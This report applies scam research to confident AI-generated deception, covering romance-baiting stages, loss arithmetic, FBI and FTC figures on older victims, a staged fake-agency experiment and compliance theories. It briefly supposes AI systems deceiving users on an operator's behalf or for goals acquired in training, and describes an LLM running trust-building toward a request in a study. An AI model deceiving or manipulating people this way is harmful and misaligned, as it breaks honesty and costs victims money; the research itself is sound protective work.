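# What scam research predicts about victims of confident AI-generated deception

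## What is a confidence fraud, and where does AI enter it?

A confidence fraud, or scam, is a crime in which an offender wins the victim's trust and the victim then willingly hands over money or information. Examples include romance scams, fake investments and callers who pose as the victim's bank. Criminologists and psychologists have long studied who loses money this way, how offenders gain trust, and what stops a payment. Their findings are now also useful for studying confident AI-generated deception, which is false or misleading content that an AI system produces and presents as certain. Such content may serve a criminal, the system's operator or a goal the system acquired in training. How well scam research predicts who will be harmed depends on how closely the deception resembles confidence fraud, and the resemblance is only partial.

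### The victim makes the payment

*Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) separates scams from other fraud by who authorises the transaction. A scammer gains the victim's trust and tricks them into authorising the payment, whereas in other fraud the criminal authorises it, for instance with stolen login details. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database puts both under "fraud or scam". The three researchers read 300 of those complaints and classed 64% as scams.

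Two American cases show the difference between a thief who defeats a victim's security and a fraudster who persuades the victim to get round it. In February 2024, someone moved about $340,000 in bitcoin out of a wallet belonging to a victim in Ashtabula, Ohio, who had neither started nor approved the transfer, according to *United States Seeks to Forfeit 200,000 Tether (“USDT”) Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio). According to allegations in *United States Attorney’s Office Files Civil Forfeiture Action to Recover Proceeds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts), a Massachusetts resident matched on Tinder with a self-described financial adviser and sent about $504,353 to a trading platform that investigators believe was fake. When the transfers raised a suspicion flag on the victim's legitimate account, people from the platform allegedly explained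 how to get round the restrictions, and the victim kept sending money.

British banks count the two kinds separately. For 2025, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives losses of £576.4 million in 248,070 cases of authorised fraud and £703.4 million in 3,814,128 cases of unauthorised fraud. Authorised fraud made up 6% of the cases but 45% of the money, with an average loss of about £2,320 per case, compared with £184 for unauthorised fraud. A "case" is a defrauded card or account, so one person can account for several. The banks' categories also differ slightly from the definition above. When criminals talk customers out of the one-time passcodes that approve card payments, UK Finance counts the losses as unauthorised, even though the victim handed over the code willingly. The £576.4 million therefore understates losses to confidence fraud.

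### Contact, trust-building and extraction

Romance-baiting, which prosecutors often call "pig butchering", is a scam that builds an emotional relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages, Hook (contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction). Al Levine, an 82-year-old retired sportswriter, went through all three and told his story in AARP's *How I Lost My Life Savings in 76 Days* (2026).

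A stranger texted Levine about a barbecue the next day. He normally ignored such messages, but a memorial gathering for a colleague that weekend was to include a picnic, so he wrote back to ask whether the text was about that. The sender had apparently got the wrong number, but she kept talking and introduced herself as Daisy Miller, 37, the owner of a jewellery business in Los Angeles.

She spent weeks building Levine's trust with photographs, reports of where she was that day, and a meal they cooked "together" by text one Friday night. Levine checked on her by trying the fraud division of the Los Angeles police and running ten of her pictures through a reverse image search. He found nothing and, by his own account, dropped his guard completely.

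The extraction stage began when Daisy sent a screenshot of $78,000 in overnight trading profits. Levine told his financial adviser that he needed a car, then put $20,000 into what turned out to be a copy of a real trading site. The first night, the site showed a profit of $1,920. He sent $70,000 more in early September, then the rest of his investments, then a $20,000 loan. By 6 October the site showed a balance of $1.3 million, but it required him to pay $216,000 in capital gains tax before he could withdraw any of it. A nephew who works as a software engineer looked at the account and found that the money had gone straight to the scammers, a loss of $271,000.

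Offenders frequently let victims withdraw some early "profits", according to *Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of $848,247 in Cryptocurrency from Confidence Scams*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. A trial withdrawal is about the best test a cautious investor can think of, but the offender controls the result.

*Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of online romance fraud, reports that the model researchers cite most often, by Whitty, instead divides the process into five stages: the ideal profile, grooming, the request for money, sexual abuse and revelation. Not every victim goes through all of them, and real cases can be much less orderly than either model. *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’* (Linderman, 2026) uses more than 10,000 messages to tell the story of Jean Booth, who sent over $90,000 in 237 days to a soldier who did not exist. Throughout that time,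 she alternated between doubt, apology and further payments. About six weeks into the relationship, she told him that part of her had known all along. Two days later she apologised and sent $7,800.

Cases like Booth's show why several terms need to be kept apart. Exposure is being contacted by a scammer or meeting deceptive content. Susceptibility is how likely a person is to believe or comply once exposed. Compliance is doing what the deceiver asks, whether or not the person believes or likes them. Victimisation is the loss of money, information or something else of value. Booth complied while half disbelieving, so a researcher who asked her only whether she thought the soldier was real would have learned little about whether she would pay.

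### Three ways in for AI

AI can do part of a human scammer's work. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, can translate messages, polish their tone or draft the next reply. Insiders described all of these uses to Gressel and colleagues. Other software copies voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to them in 2025. A scammer who uses AI as a tool still decides whom to pursue and when to ask for money, so most of what criminologists know about scammers should still apply with little adjustment.

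AI can also conduct the conversation itself. Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews ran into 2025, had heard of LLMs automating the opening contact, but not of one handling all the trust-building, or a whole scam, without people. For an experiment, they built a system that did the trust-building, which suggests AI can do this even if scammers were not yet known to use it that way. Research on human offenders is a less reliable guide to AI-run conversations, since much of it describes people who get tired, work in shifts and can manage only a limited number of chats at once.

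Finally, an ordinary assistant can confidently tell its own user something false even when no scammer is involved. Chadalavada and colleagues found a small example in 2024 when they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to sort consumer complaints. It described a credit repair firm as known and reputable, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had fined the firm for illegal fees and deceptive advertising.

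That was an honest error rather than deception, since nothing suggests that the praise served a criminal, an operator or any goal of the model's. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts scams under malicious use and unreliable output under malfunctions. Studies of errors are still useful because the user may see the same thing in both cases, an assured sentence with no outward sign that it is wrong. Researchers can use mistakes to measure how people respond to expressed certainty, meaning how sure a source sounds, whatever its accuracy.

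Error studies cannot measure the effect of deliberate choice. Errors occur wherever the model is weak, while a deceiver chooses the falsehood and the person to tell it to, and has an answer ready for objections. When Booth found her soldier's photographs on a stranger's Facebook page, the soldier told her that someone was using his pictures, and she wavered. Error studies therefore probably understate what a deliberate deceiver could achieve with the same tone.

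### The arithmetic of a scam

The money that a scam campaign takes is the product of four terms:

loss = people contacted × share who reply × share of those who pay × average payment

In an invented example, a group sends 100,000 texts and 1% of the recipients reply, which gives it 1,000 conversations. If 5% of those people pay $2,000 each, the group has 50 victims and takes $100,000. The other 99,950 people lose nothing, so a message can look absurd to nearly everyone who gets it and still make money. This also helps explain Levine's barbecue text, since a text like that, sent to enough phones, will reach somebody with a picnic that weekend.

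AI could increase any of the terms. It lets scammers contact more people by writing cheaply in many languages, and more varied opening messages might raise the share who reply. A system that converses well could increase the share who pay, or keep them paying for longer. Because the terms multiply, a 20% rise in each of the four slightly more than doubles the total, to about $207,000.

The formula leaves out the labour of holding those 1,000 conversations. If a team can keep up with only 400 of them, picked at random, the takings drop to $40,000. Software that handled the other 600 as persuasively as the staff would recover the other $60,000. Real teams do not pick at random. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described dropping people who had little money, replied rarely or kept doubting. The people automation would add are therefore probably worse prospects, and the gain would probably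 be smaller than $60,000. But scammers have tended to leave these people alone, which makes forecasts based on past victims less reliable.

British figures show that the terms can change independently. Between 2024 and 2025, authorised fraud cases rose by 7% and losses by 19%, so the average loss per case rose from about £2,090 to about £2,320. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, as criminals took smaller amounts from many more cards. Neither trend is evidence about AI. UK Finance also records a loss when somebody confirms the fraud, which for romance and investment scams can be years after it began.

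The first two terms hardly matter when an assistant misinforms its own user, because the user opened the conversation and is waiting for the answer. The remaining terms are how many people ask a question that the assistant gets wrong, how many of them act on the answer, and how much they lose as a result.

### What the FBI's totals count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from people who believe they are victims. For 2025 it counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the previous year's count as 859,532 complaints. The 2025 totals cover all internet crime, including ransomware and data breaches. The FBI classed 452,868 of those complaints, with $17.697 billion in losses, as cyber-enabled fraud.

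The 2025 edition was the first with a section on AI. It lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The label "AI Related" means only that the complaint refers to AI, so a case is counted only if the victim notices or suspects AI and mentions it. Levine could hardly have been sure that AI was involved. The detective on his case thought Daisy's photographs were probably either stolen or AI-generated, and if an LLM wrote her messages, the texts on his phone might not have shown it. The label can also overcount, because a fake investment that its sellers advertise as an AI trading system fits the definition even if people wrote the whole pitch.

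Investment complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. The FBI takes this gap to show that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. Gressel and colleagues provide better support, since insiders mentioned daily use of AI in all 34 of the study's most recent insider interviews.

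The mean loss is about $39,900 for AI-related complaints, nearly double the $20,699 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, makes up about a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of the total. In the FBI's Confidence/Romance category, the mean loss is lower for complaints that mention AI, at about $30,400, than for the category as a whole, at about $40,100. These averages are rough because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

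Totals also depend on who collects them. The FBI recorded 23,159 Confidence/Romance complaints for 2025, with losses of $929 million. Linderman, using Federal Trade Commission data, reports that more than 49,000 Americans lost $1.3 billion to romance scams in the same year. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a case like Levine's could be counted under either romance or investment.

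### What each kind of evidence can measure

| Evidence | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Victimisation: reported losses by type of crime | Omits victims who never noticed or never reported, and everyone who refused |
| Surveys | Exposure and victimisation across a population, reported or not | Relies on memory and on willingness to admit a loss |
| Laboratory tasks | Susceptibility, and what changes it | Participants know they are in a study and have little to lose |
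| Simulated scams | Compliance with an actual request | Researchers cannot take people's savings, and samples are often small |

Complaints show how much victims paid, which is the last part of the loss formula. They contain almost nothing about the earlier parts and don't include a scammer's reply rate. Surveys can fill some of this gap by asking people who never went to the police or their bank. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), for instance, covers how common authorised payment fraud is in the UK and what happened when people reported it.

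Victims' written accounts include details that totals lack, but they can leave out things that happened, since people write down what seems relevant to them afterwards. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), 1,427 of 2,570 victims described how the scammer built the relationship. The other 1,143 scams may have included that stage too. Tracing cryptocurrency doesn't depend on victims' reports, and one such study put direct losses to romance-baiting at $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. But as *Victim as a Service* (2025) points out, wallet records don't show the lures and tactics that led to the payments.

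Simulated scams come closest to observing compliance directly. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, one human and one an LLM, believing both to be human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Unlike complaint data, this design lets researchers change who is talking while keeping the plan of the conversation much the same. However, installing an app is a much smaller request than transferring $20,000, and the volunteers came from one researcher's university community and its networks. Evidence about assistants that mislead their own users relies even more on experiments, because IC3 collects reports of crime and a chatbot's wrong answer is not a crime.

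## Who loses money to scams?

Older adults report losing money to scams less often than younger adults, though many people picture the typical victim as old. When older adults do lose money, they lose more. Both patterns appear in the 2024 and 2025 figures from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' reports of fraud. The FTC published the 2024 figures in its December 2025 report to Congress on people aged 60 and over, and the 2025 figures in a newer edition dated 19 October 2026.

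### Fewer losses, but larger ones

People aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports in 2025, and about 123,000 of them described a loss of money (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The FTC found that this group was 14% less likely than adults aged 18 to 59 to report losing money, after adjusting for population size (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). The older group's median loss was about $900, and the median for people aged 80 and over was $2,000, the highest of any age group.

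Almazora notes that losses over $100,000 made up only 6% of the losses older adults reported in 2025 but 70% of the money they reported losing. Relative to population, older adults reported losses that large more than twice as often as younger adults.

The earlier edition, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding a loss when a scammer reaches them, more inclined to report failed attempts, or both, and allows for other factors. A habit of reporting failed attempts would explain why 74% of older adults' reports involve no loss, but not why a smaller share of older adults than of younger adults report losing money. That smaller share must mean that older adults either lose money less often or report their losses less often.

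Some evidence suggests that victims' silence affects the data on who loses money. In 2024, relatives, carers or other people filed about 16% of the reports made directly to the FTC about people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any other age group. The median loss in the reports filed by others was $6,000, compared with $1,650 across all loss reports for that age group. Families probably notice when a parent's savings disappear but miss many of the smaller payments.

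The Better Business Bureau, a non-profit network that also collects scam reports, gets a different ranking. BBB (2026) found that among people who reported a scam, those aged 65 and over were the most likely to have lost money. It calls this share "susceptibility", but the figure covers only people who filed a report, so it depends heavily on who reports scams that failed. The rankings may differ because the two organisations hear from different people. The bureau's median losses don't rise steadily with age, and were highest among people aged 65 and over and those aged 25 to 34.

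Nobody knows how much goes unreported. The FTC puts the true cost to older adults in 2025 at between roughly $13 billion and $119.5 billion. Most of that range comes from the assumption about how many people report losses of $10,000 or more, which the FTC explains in the 2025 edition. When an economist matched customer records from nine of the agency's cases to its complaints database, only 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. The top estimate applies these rates to all losses, so it counts every dollar reported as part of a loss of $1,000 or more as about $15. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. The bottom estimate assumes that everyone who lost that much reported it.

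The obvious reason older people lose more is that they have more money. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that Baby Boomers hold about 51% of American wealth and Millennials 11%. The mix of scams could also contribute, since some types cost victims more than others, but the FBI's figures show losses rising with age even within one type, cryptocurrency investment fraud. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $25,000 for people in their twenties, $48,000 for those in their thirties, $86,000 in their forties, $140,000 in their fifties and $202,000 from 60 upwards. The lack of a sudden jump at 60 is roughly what one would expect if scammers take what people have.

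### Did losses rise by 37% or by 60%?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $7.748 billion in losses by people aged 60 and over in 2025. The FBI's page on elder fraud shows that losses rose by 59% from 2024, while complaints rose by 37%, to 201,266. AARP's *New FBI Report* correctly puts the increase in losses at about 60%, but HSToday mistakenly gives the 37% rise in complaints as the rise in losses.

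The two percentages imply that the average loss grew by about 16%, to $38,500. Nearly half of the extra complaints concerned phishing or spoofing, which cost older people relatively little. Most of the increase in losses came from investment fraud, which cost them $3.52 billion, up from $1.83 billion.

The FBI's average loss of $38,500 and the FTC's median loss of $900 can both be correct. A few six-figure losses raise the average but barely change the median. The two agencies also count different things: the FBI counts internet crime, while the FTC counts consumer fraud more broadly.

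People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 (14%) of the complaints that the FBI labels "AI Related", with losses of $352 million. They filed 20% of all complaints. Since the label depends on the victim noticing AI, the lower share could mean that scams using AI reach older people less often or that older people recognise AI less often. The FTC's new edition has no data on scams that use AI, as Novak notes, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

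### A fake agency contacts 644 older people

Complaints depend on people recognising a scam and admitting to it. To avoid this problem, researchers at the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago ran a harmless scam themselves with the investor education foundation of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

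The 644 participants already belonged to a long-running study of ageing. On average they were 85.6 years old and had 16 years of education. Of the group, 78% were women, 92% were White, and 82 people had dementia. The team invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" that supposedly managed files for Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes. In October and November 2021 it sent each participant two letters about a possible breach of their account and emailed the 223 who had an email address on file. A live agent also tried to phone every participant twice. The agent said there was suspicious activity on the account, asked whether a requested change was genuine, and sought personal information.

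Yu and colleagues grouped the participants by how they responded. The largest group, 441 people (68.5%), neither answered the calls nor rang the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) talked to the agent sceptically. They refused to cooperate, questioned the caller's intentions or asked what the task force was, and gave no personal information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) engaged without scepticism, which the researchers call "conversion". Nearly three quarters of them provided personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

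The 68.5% never heard the agent's pitch, so they can't be counted as having resisted it. Of the 203 people who did hear it, 52% converted. The overall rate of 16.4% is therefore the product of exposure to the call (31.5%) and susceptibility once on the line (52%). People who rang the number themselves converted more often (12 of 17) than those who answered a call (94 of 186). Some people in the "no engagement" group may also have visited the fake agency's website, which had 246 visits, to which the team could link only 20 participants.

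Conversion is also much less serious than losing money, since someone who merely confirmed that they had not changed their address counted as converted. However, Yu and colleagues think their estimate is probably low, because real criminals impersonate agencies that people have heard of.

Three characteristics differed between the groups. The sceptics had the highest cognitive scores, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the people who never engaged. They also averaged 80% on a test of financial literacy, compared with 73% for the converts. The converts had the lowest scam awareness. When the team left out everyone with dementia, the gaps in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but the gap in scam awareness remained. The paper compares the groups on 20 characteristics, so about one "significant" difference would be expected by chance. Only the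 difference in scam awareness, with a p-value below 0.001, would remain significant after a strict correction for this. The result doesn't show that teaching people about scams protects them, since people who know about scams may differ in other ways too.

### Predictors of exposure, susceptibility and loss

The paper's counts also show why **cognitive decline** can look harmless in one study and dangerous in another. Only 19 of the 82 people with dementia (23%) spoke to the agent, compared with 33% of the other participants. But 15 of those 19 (79%) converted, compared with 49% of the people without dementia who spoke to the agent. These differences nearly cancelled out, so 18% of all participants with dementia converted, compared with 16% of the rest. A researcher who looked only at these totals would have seen almost no effect. Nineteen people are too few for a precise estimate, however.

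Lower overall cognition is associated with greater susceptibility to fraud. Boyle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between the two measures, cited in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review by Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022). The association is modest, with cognition accounting for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility between people. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, University of Florida researchers sent simulated phishing emails to volunteers who did not know the emails were part of the study. They linked vulnerability to older age, lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

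The main objection, from Ross and colleagues, whom Shang and colleagues also discuss, is that experience and caution may make up for slower thinking when a scammer calls. Memory research shows a similar pattern. Younger adults do better than older ones at laboratory tests of remembering to carry out a planned task, but older adults do better at it in everyday life. The evidence that cognitive decline raises susceptibility is moderately strong, and stronger than for any other predictor here apart from scam awareness. There is much less evidence on whether cognitive decline affects how much victims lose.

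In the experiment that FINRA's own foundation helped to run, Yu and colleagues found practically identical loneliness scores in all three groups, and no significant difference in risk aversion or the size of people's social networks. These results do not support FINRA's view, reported by InvestmentNews, that loneliness and risk-taking make older Americans prime fraud targets.

I doubt that the phone call would be a good test of loneliness, given Al Levine's account of his weeks with "Daisy".

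Loneliness may make people more exposed and more susceptible to romance scams in particular. These scams offer little but company at first, and someone who wants company has more reason to answer a stranger and keep talking. Some other scams, such as a call about a benefits account, offer no company. The evidence that loneliness makes people more vulnerable to scams in general is weak.

**Recent life shocks**, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job, are harder to assess because the Rush comparison did not include them. The closest factor it measured was depression, and findings on that conflict. Shang and colleagues cite a study by James and colleagues in which more depressed older people were more susceptible to fraud, but Yu and colleagues found the same median number of depressive symptoms in all three groups. Shocks that hit everyone at once do seem to affect exposure, because criminals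 build their pitches around them. A US Senate committee reported that older Americans lost $100 million to COVID-19 frauds in 2020, but that doesn't show that a recently widowed person is easier to persuade.

**Financial strain** plausibly raises exposure to some scams and lowers the dollar size of the loss. People in debt are obvious targets for anyone selling debt relief. The FTC is suing the operators of a programme called Accelerated Debt, who allegedly targeted older consumers, posed as their banks or as government agencies, and falsely promised to cut their debts by 75% or more. But a person with no savings has less to lose, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers drop such people. In the Rush experiment, 6.1% of the converts were financially fragile, compared with 2.3% of the sceptics, but only 27 participants were financially fragile in total, so the difference could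 easily be due to chance. Even a small loss can do more damage to a poor household than a large loss does to a rich one.

**Low self-control** might lead people both to answer risky offers and to accept them. Shang and colleagues list it among the traits that may be connected with older people's susceptibility. Yu and colleagues measured a similar trait, temporal discounting, which is how strongly a person prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The sceptics were the most patient group for both small and large sums, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.08 and p = 0.11), so the result only hints at a link with susceptibility.

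Criminologists usually explain the role of risky online routines with routine activity theory. The theory holds that a crime requires an offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone or anything able to prevent it, and it focuses on how people's daily habits expose them to these conditions. Complaint figures fit this emphasis on exposure. Scams that began on social media cost older Americans $750 million in 2025, more than those that began any other way, according to Almazora. People aged 80 and over were an exception in the 2024 figures, losing far more to scams that began with a phone call.

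The size of the loss also varies with how the scammer makes contact. The median loss was $3,000 for phone scams and $599 for scams that began on social media, probably because the two channels carry different kinds of scams. People who are contacted often are not necessarily gullible. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, which applies the theory in Hong Kong, quotes an interviewee whom a caller had congratulated on winning a lucky draw. The interviewee asked why the organisers needed a name and identity card number that they should already have had.

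Studying **overconfidence** requires separate measures of people's judgement and their opinion of it. The Rush comparison measured what participants knew about finance but not how much they thought they knew. The closest result in Shang and colleagues' review comes from Yang and colleagues' survey of 255 older people. Those who feared ageing more tended to be more gullible, and their sense of security and control seemed to be part of the reason. However, a sense of control is not the same as overconfidence in one's judgement. Levine's case shows how overconfidence could increase a loss, since he relaxed after his own checks on Daisy found nothing, but one case cannot show how common this is.

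**Earlier victimisation** clearly raises exposure. Criminals contact people who have already lost money and offer to recover it, sometimes posing as law firms or the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that total may include money lost in the original scams. It is much less clear whether past victims are also easier to persuade. In the Rush experiment, 7 of the 19 self-reported past victims who spoke to the agent (37%) converted, compared with 54% of the others. The difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if past victims were easier to persuade. People who lose money twice may do so more because scammers have their contact details than because they are unusually susceptible.

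### The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

Staging a scam is slow and ethically awkward, so many researchers use questionnaires instead. In the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which the psychologist David Modic helped develop, people rate how far they agree with statements about their habits and attitudes. Their answers give scores for traits such as self-control, sensation-seeking, willingness to take risks, the need to be consistent, and openness to social influence. The reasoning is that scammers use ordinary persuasion for criminal ends, so how people respond to persuasion in general should show where they are vulnerable.

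Shang and colleagues list two results under the scale's name. In a study of 639 older people without dementia, James and colleagues found that those who were older or had lower cognition, poorer well-being or lower literacy were more susceptible. Shao and colleagues found that credulity, meaning believing a particular claim too easily, may make older adults more vulnerable to online fraud, rather than general trust, which is expecting most people to be honest. The Rush experiment is at least partly consistent with this, since trust scores did not differ significantly between people who converted and people who were sceptical.

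Any questionnaire of this kind relies on people knowing themselves, so someone who wrongly believes they are hard to fool will get a reassuring score. Many studies also measure only what people say they would do. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* tested responses to a letter announcing a prize, and acknowledges that it could not check whether participants would really have phoned to claim it.

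Questionnaires show some promise. The scam-awareness score in the Rush study also came from a questionnaire, and it was the best predictor of what people did when the agent called. But the gap between converts and sceptics was only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the two groups overlapped heavily. A score like this can describe a group's susceptibility, but it doesn't show who will be contacted or how much money they have.

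### Different scams, different victims

Victims' ages vary widely by type of scam. These shares come from complaints to the FBI in 2025. About a fifth of all complaints gave no age, so the true shares for people aged 60 and over are probably somewhat higher.

| Type of scam | Share of complaints from people aged 60+ | Share of losses | Average loss, aged 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, sweepstakes or inheritance | 50% | 70% | $49,000 |
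| Tech or customer support | 45% | 49% | $48,800 |
| Confidence/Romance | 44% | 63% | $57,300 |
| Government impersonation | 27% | 52% | $47,900 |
| Investment | 23% | 41% | $207,900 |
| Employment | 12% | 22% | $27,600 |

The FTC's figures, which take population into account, are similar. Almazora reports that in 2025 older adults were 324% more likely than younger ones (more than four times as likely) to report losing money to a tech support scam. They were also 112% more likely to report losing money to a prize or sweepstakes scam and 48% more likely to a romance scam. In 2024, the FTC found them much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to investment, job or online shopping scams.

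The likelihood of a loss and its size need separate treatment. Older adults are less likely to report a loss to investment fraud, for example, but it takes more of their money than any other scam. Targeting investment fraud therefore makes more sense for reducing their total losses than for reducing the number of older victims.

Each type of scam requires something different of its victim. An investment scam needs a person with savings or access to a loan. A fake employer needs someone who wants work, and a fake technician needs someone who is unsure what a warning on the screen means. Romance scammers can choose an identity to suit the people they hope to reach. Novak describes complaints from women who believed they were in touch with the actor Johnny Depp, including a woman in her sixties in Alabama who lost $350,000. Many people who would dismiss that message might well transfer their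 money to "protect" it if their bank appeared to call.

These profiles can also change quickly. In a task scam, a fake employer pays people in an app for simple, repetitive work, then tells them to deposit their own money before they can withdraw their earnings. The FTC reports that such scams helped increase older adults' job-scam losses by nearly 300% between 2023 and 2024, so a 2023 profile of job-scam victims would have been out of date a year later.

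### Why studies disagree about psychology

Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on older adults and online fraud, selected from an initial 264. They found no evidence that older people are more common among victims of online fraud than people of other ages, and no consensus on how cognition, health or experience affects the risk. They advise caution about prevention programmes that rely on these findings. However, they also report that researchers in more than 60% of the studies on susceptibility attributed it to cognitive decline.

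Much of this apparent contradiction comes from confusing susceptibility with victimisation. A group can be more susceptible than average and still contain fewer victims if scammers reach it less often or its members hang up sooner. The Rush figures on dementia suggest this on a small scale. Individual studies that report clear predictors mostly measure susceptibility, often by questionnaire, whereas the claim that older people are scammed more often is about victimisation.

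The review's stated criteria admit only randomised experiments, but 9 of its 21 studies were questionnaire surveys, and 17 of the 21 came from the United States. Counting the studies that attribute falling for scams to cognition doesn't show how large the effect is. Still, the review's caution seems justified, because the correlations are modest, the experiments cover one kind of scam at a time, and a trait that matters in a month-long romance scam may not matter in a five-minute phone call.

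A predictor that works well for groups can still miss most individual victims. Among the people who spoke to the fake agency, those with dementia converted at a much higher rate, but 91 of the 106 people who converted did not have dementia.

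## How do authority cues and staged requests win compliance?

Most of the people who cooperated with the fake agency in Chicago did not have dementia, so what the caller did must be part of the explanation. Researchers have listed scammers' techniques many times, and the lists overlap a good deal. Researchers disagree more about why the techniques work, especially about whether victims fail to think or think hard about the wrong things.

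### What the main theories claim

The best-known list of compliance principles comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who worked alongside salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to observe their methods. Rhoads and Cialdini argue in *The Business of Influence* that the methods that survive should be the ones that work, because sellers whose methods fail either drop them or go out of business. Cialdini found six principles behind the surviving methods. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (consistency), copy others (social validation), agree with people they like (liking), defer to officials and experts (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity).

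In experiments, many people have followed dangerous instructions from someone who appeared to have authority. In a 1966 experiment, a stranger phoned hospital nurses, said he was a doctor and asked them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. The request broke four hospital rules, but 95% of the nurses were willing to comply. Later experiments with other drugs and requests found less obedience, though still a dangerous amount. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants gave a stranger what they believed were deadly electric shocks because a scientist told them to. When Milgram had the scientist say stop and the victim urge them to continue, nobody gave another shock. Participants were obeying the scientist's role, and a scammer on the phone can claim a similar role by giving a title and a badge number.

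Frank Stajano, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Paul Wilson, who produced and starred in the hidden-camera television show *The Real Hustle*, started from con games. Their paper describes a dozen cons, according to Schneier's *The Psychology of Being Scammed*. Its seven principles are distraction, social compliance (deference to authority), the herd, dishonesty, deception, need and greed, and time pressure. Distraction and dishonesty have no real counterpart in Cialdini's list. The dishonesty principle is that victims who have done something illegal along the way are reluctant to ask for help. A television stunt can show that a con is possible, but not how often it works or which part of it mattered.

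Psychologists at the University of Exeter studied scam techniques for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer protection agency. Their report, *The psychology of scams* (2009), draws on interviews with 25 victims and five people who nearly became victims, and on 583 scam letters, emails and web pages. The two techniques that stood out in both the interviews and the scam material were appeals to trust and authority, and "visceral triggers", which play on a basic desire or fear such as greed, pain or the wish to be liked.

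The study's other results are less clear about the role of authority. In two questionnaire surveys, victims reported more susceptibility than non-victims to nearly every kind of error, and reliance on authority did not distinguish the groups any better than the other errors did. The researchers also posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw mailings in eight versions, varying the official markings, the emotional triggers and the size of the prize. Each came with a questionnaire, and 947 people sent back usable answers. The plainest version drew the most replies (148, against 109 to 128 for each of the others), although the differences were not statistically significant. Returning a questionnaire to a university is a poor proxy for sending money to a scammer. Still, the evidence that scammers rely heavily on authority is much stronger than the evidence that official markings on a letter win them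 more victims.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that the idea of doubting usually doesn't occur to them. He considers this a sensible habit, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible without this trust. If he is right, a logo or a badge number can work without convincing anyone, as long as it doesn't give the listener a reason to start doubting.

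Truth-default theory explains belief better than compliance, though. Jean Booth kept paying her non-existent soldier despite plenty of doubts about him. Some victims in the Exeter interviews suspected that an offer was bogus but treated it as a long-odds gamble, because the prize was so large compared with the stake. Since these people already had doubts, something other than a default to belief must have kept them complying.

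### A call from the government

Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, lost $50,000 in one afternoon to callers who posed as government officials. She described it in *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box and Handed It to a Stranger* (2024).

The first caller claimed to work for Amazon and, like the agent in the Rush experiment, asked only whether some suspicious activity was genuine, in this case expensive purchases on an account in Cowles's name. She could say no easily, truthfully and without paying anything, but doing so meant accepting that there was a problem. The caller then transferred her to an "investigator" at the FTC.

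The scam then relied on **authority**. The investigator gave Cowles a badge number and already knew personal details about her. He said that criminals had used her identity and that she faced arrest. Rhoads and Cialdini note that the thought of losing something usually motivates people more than the thought of gaining something of equal value, and Cowles stood to lose her savings and her freedom.

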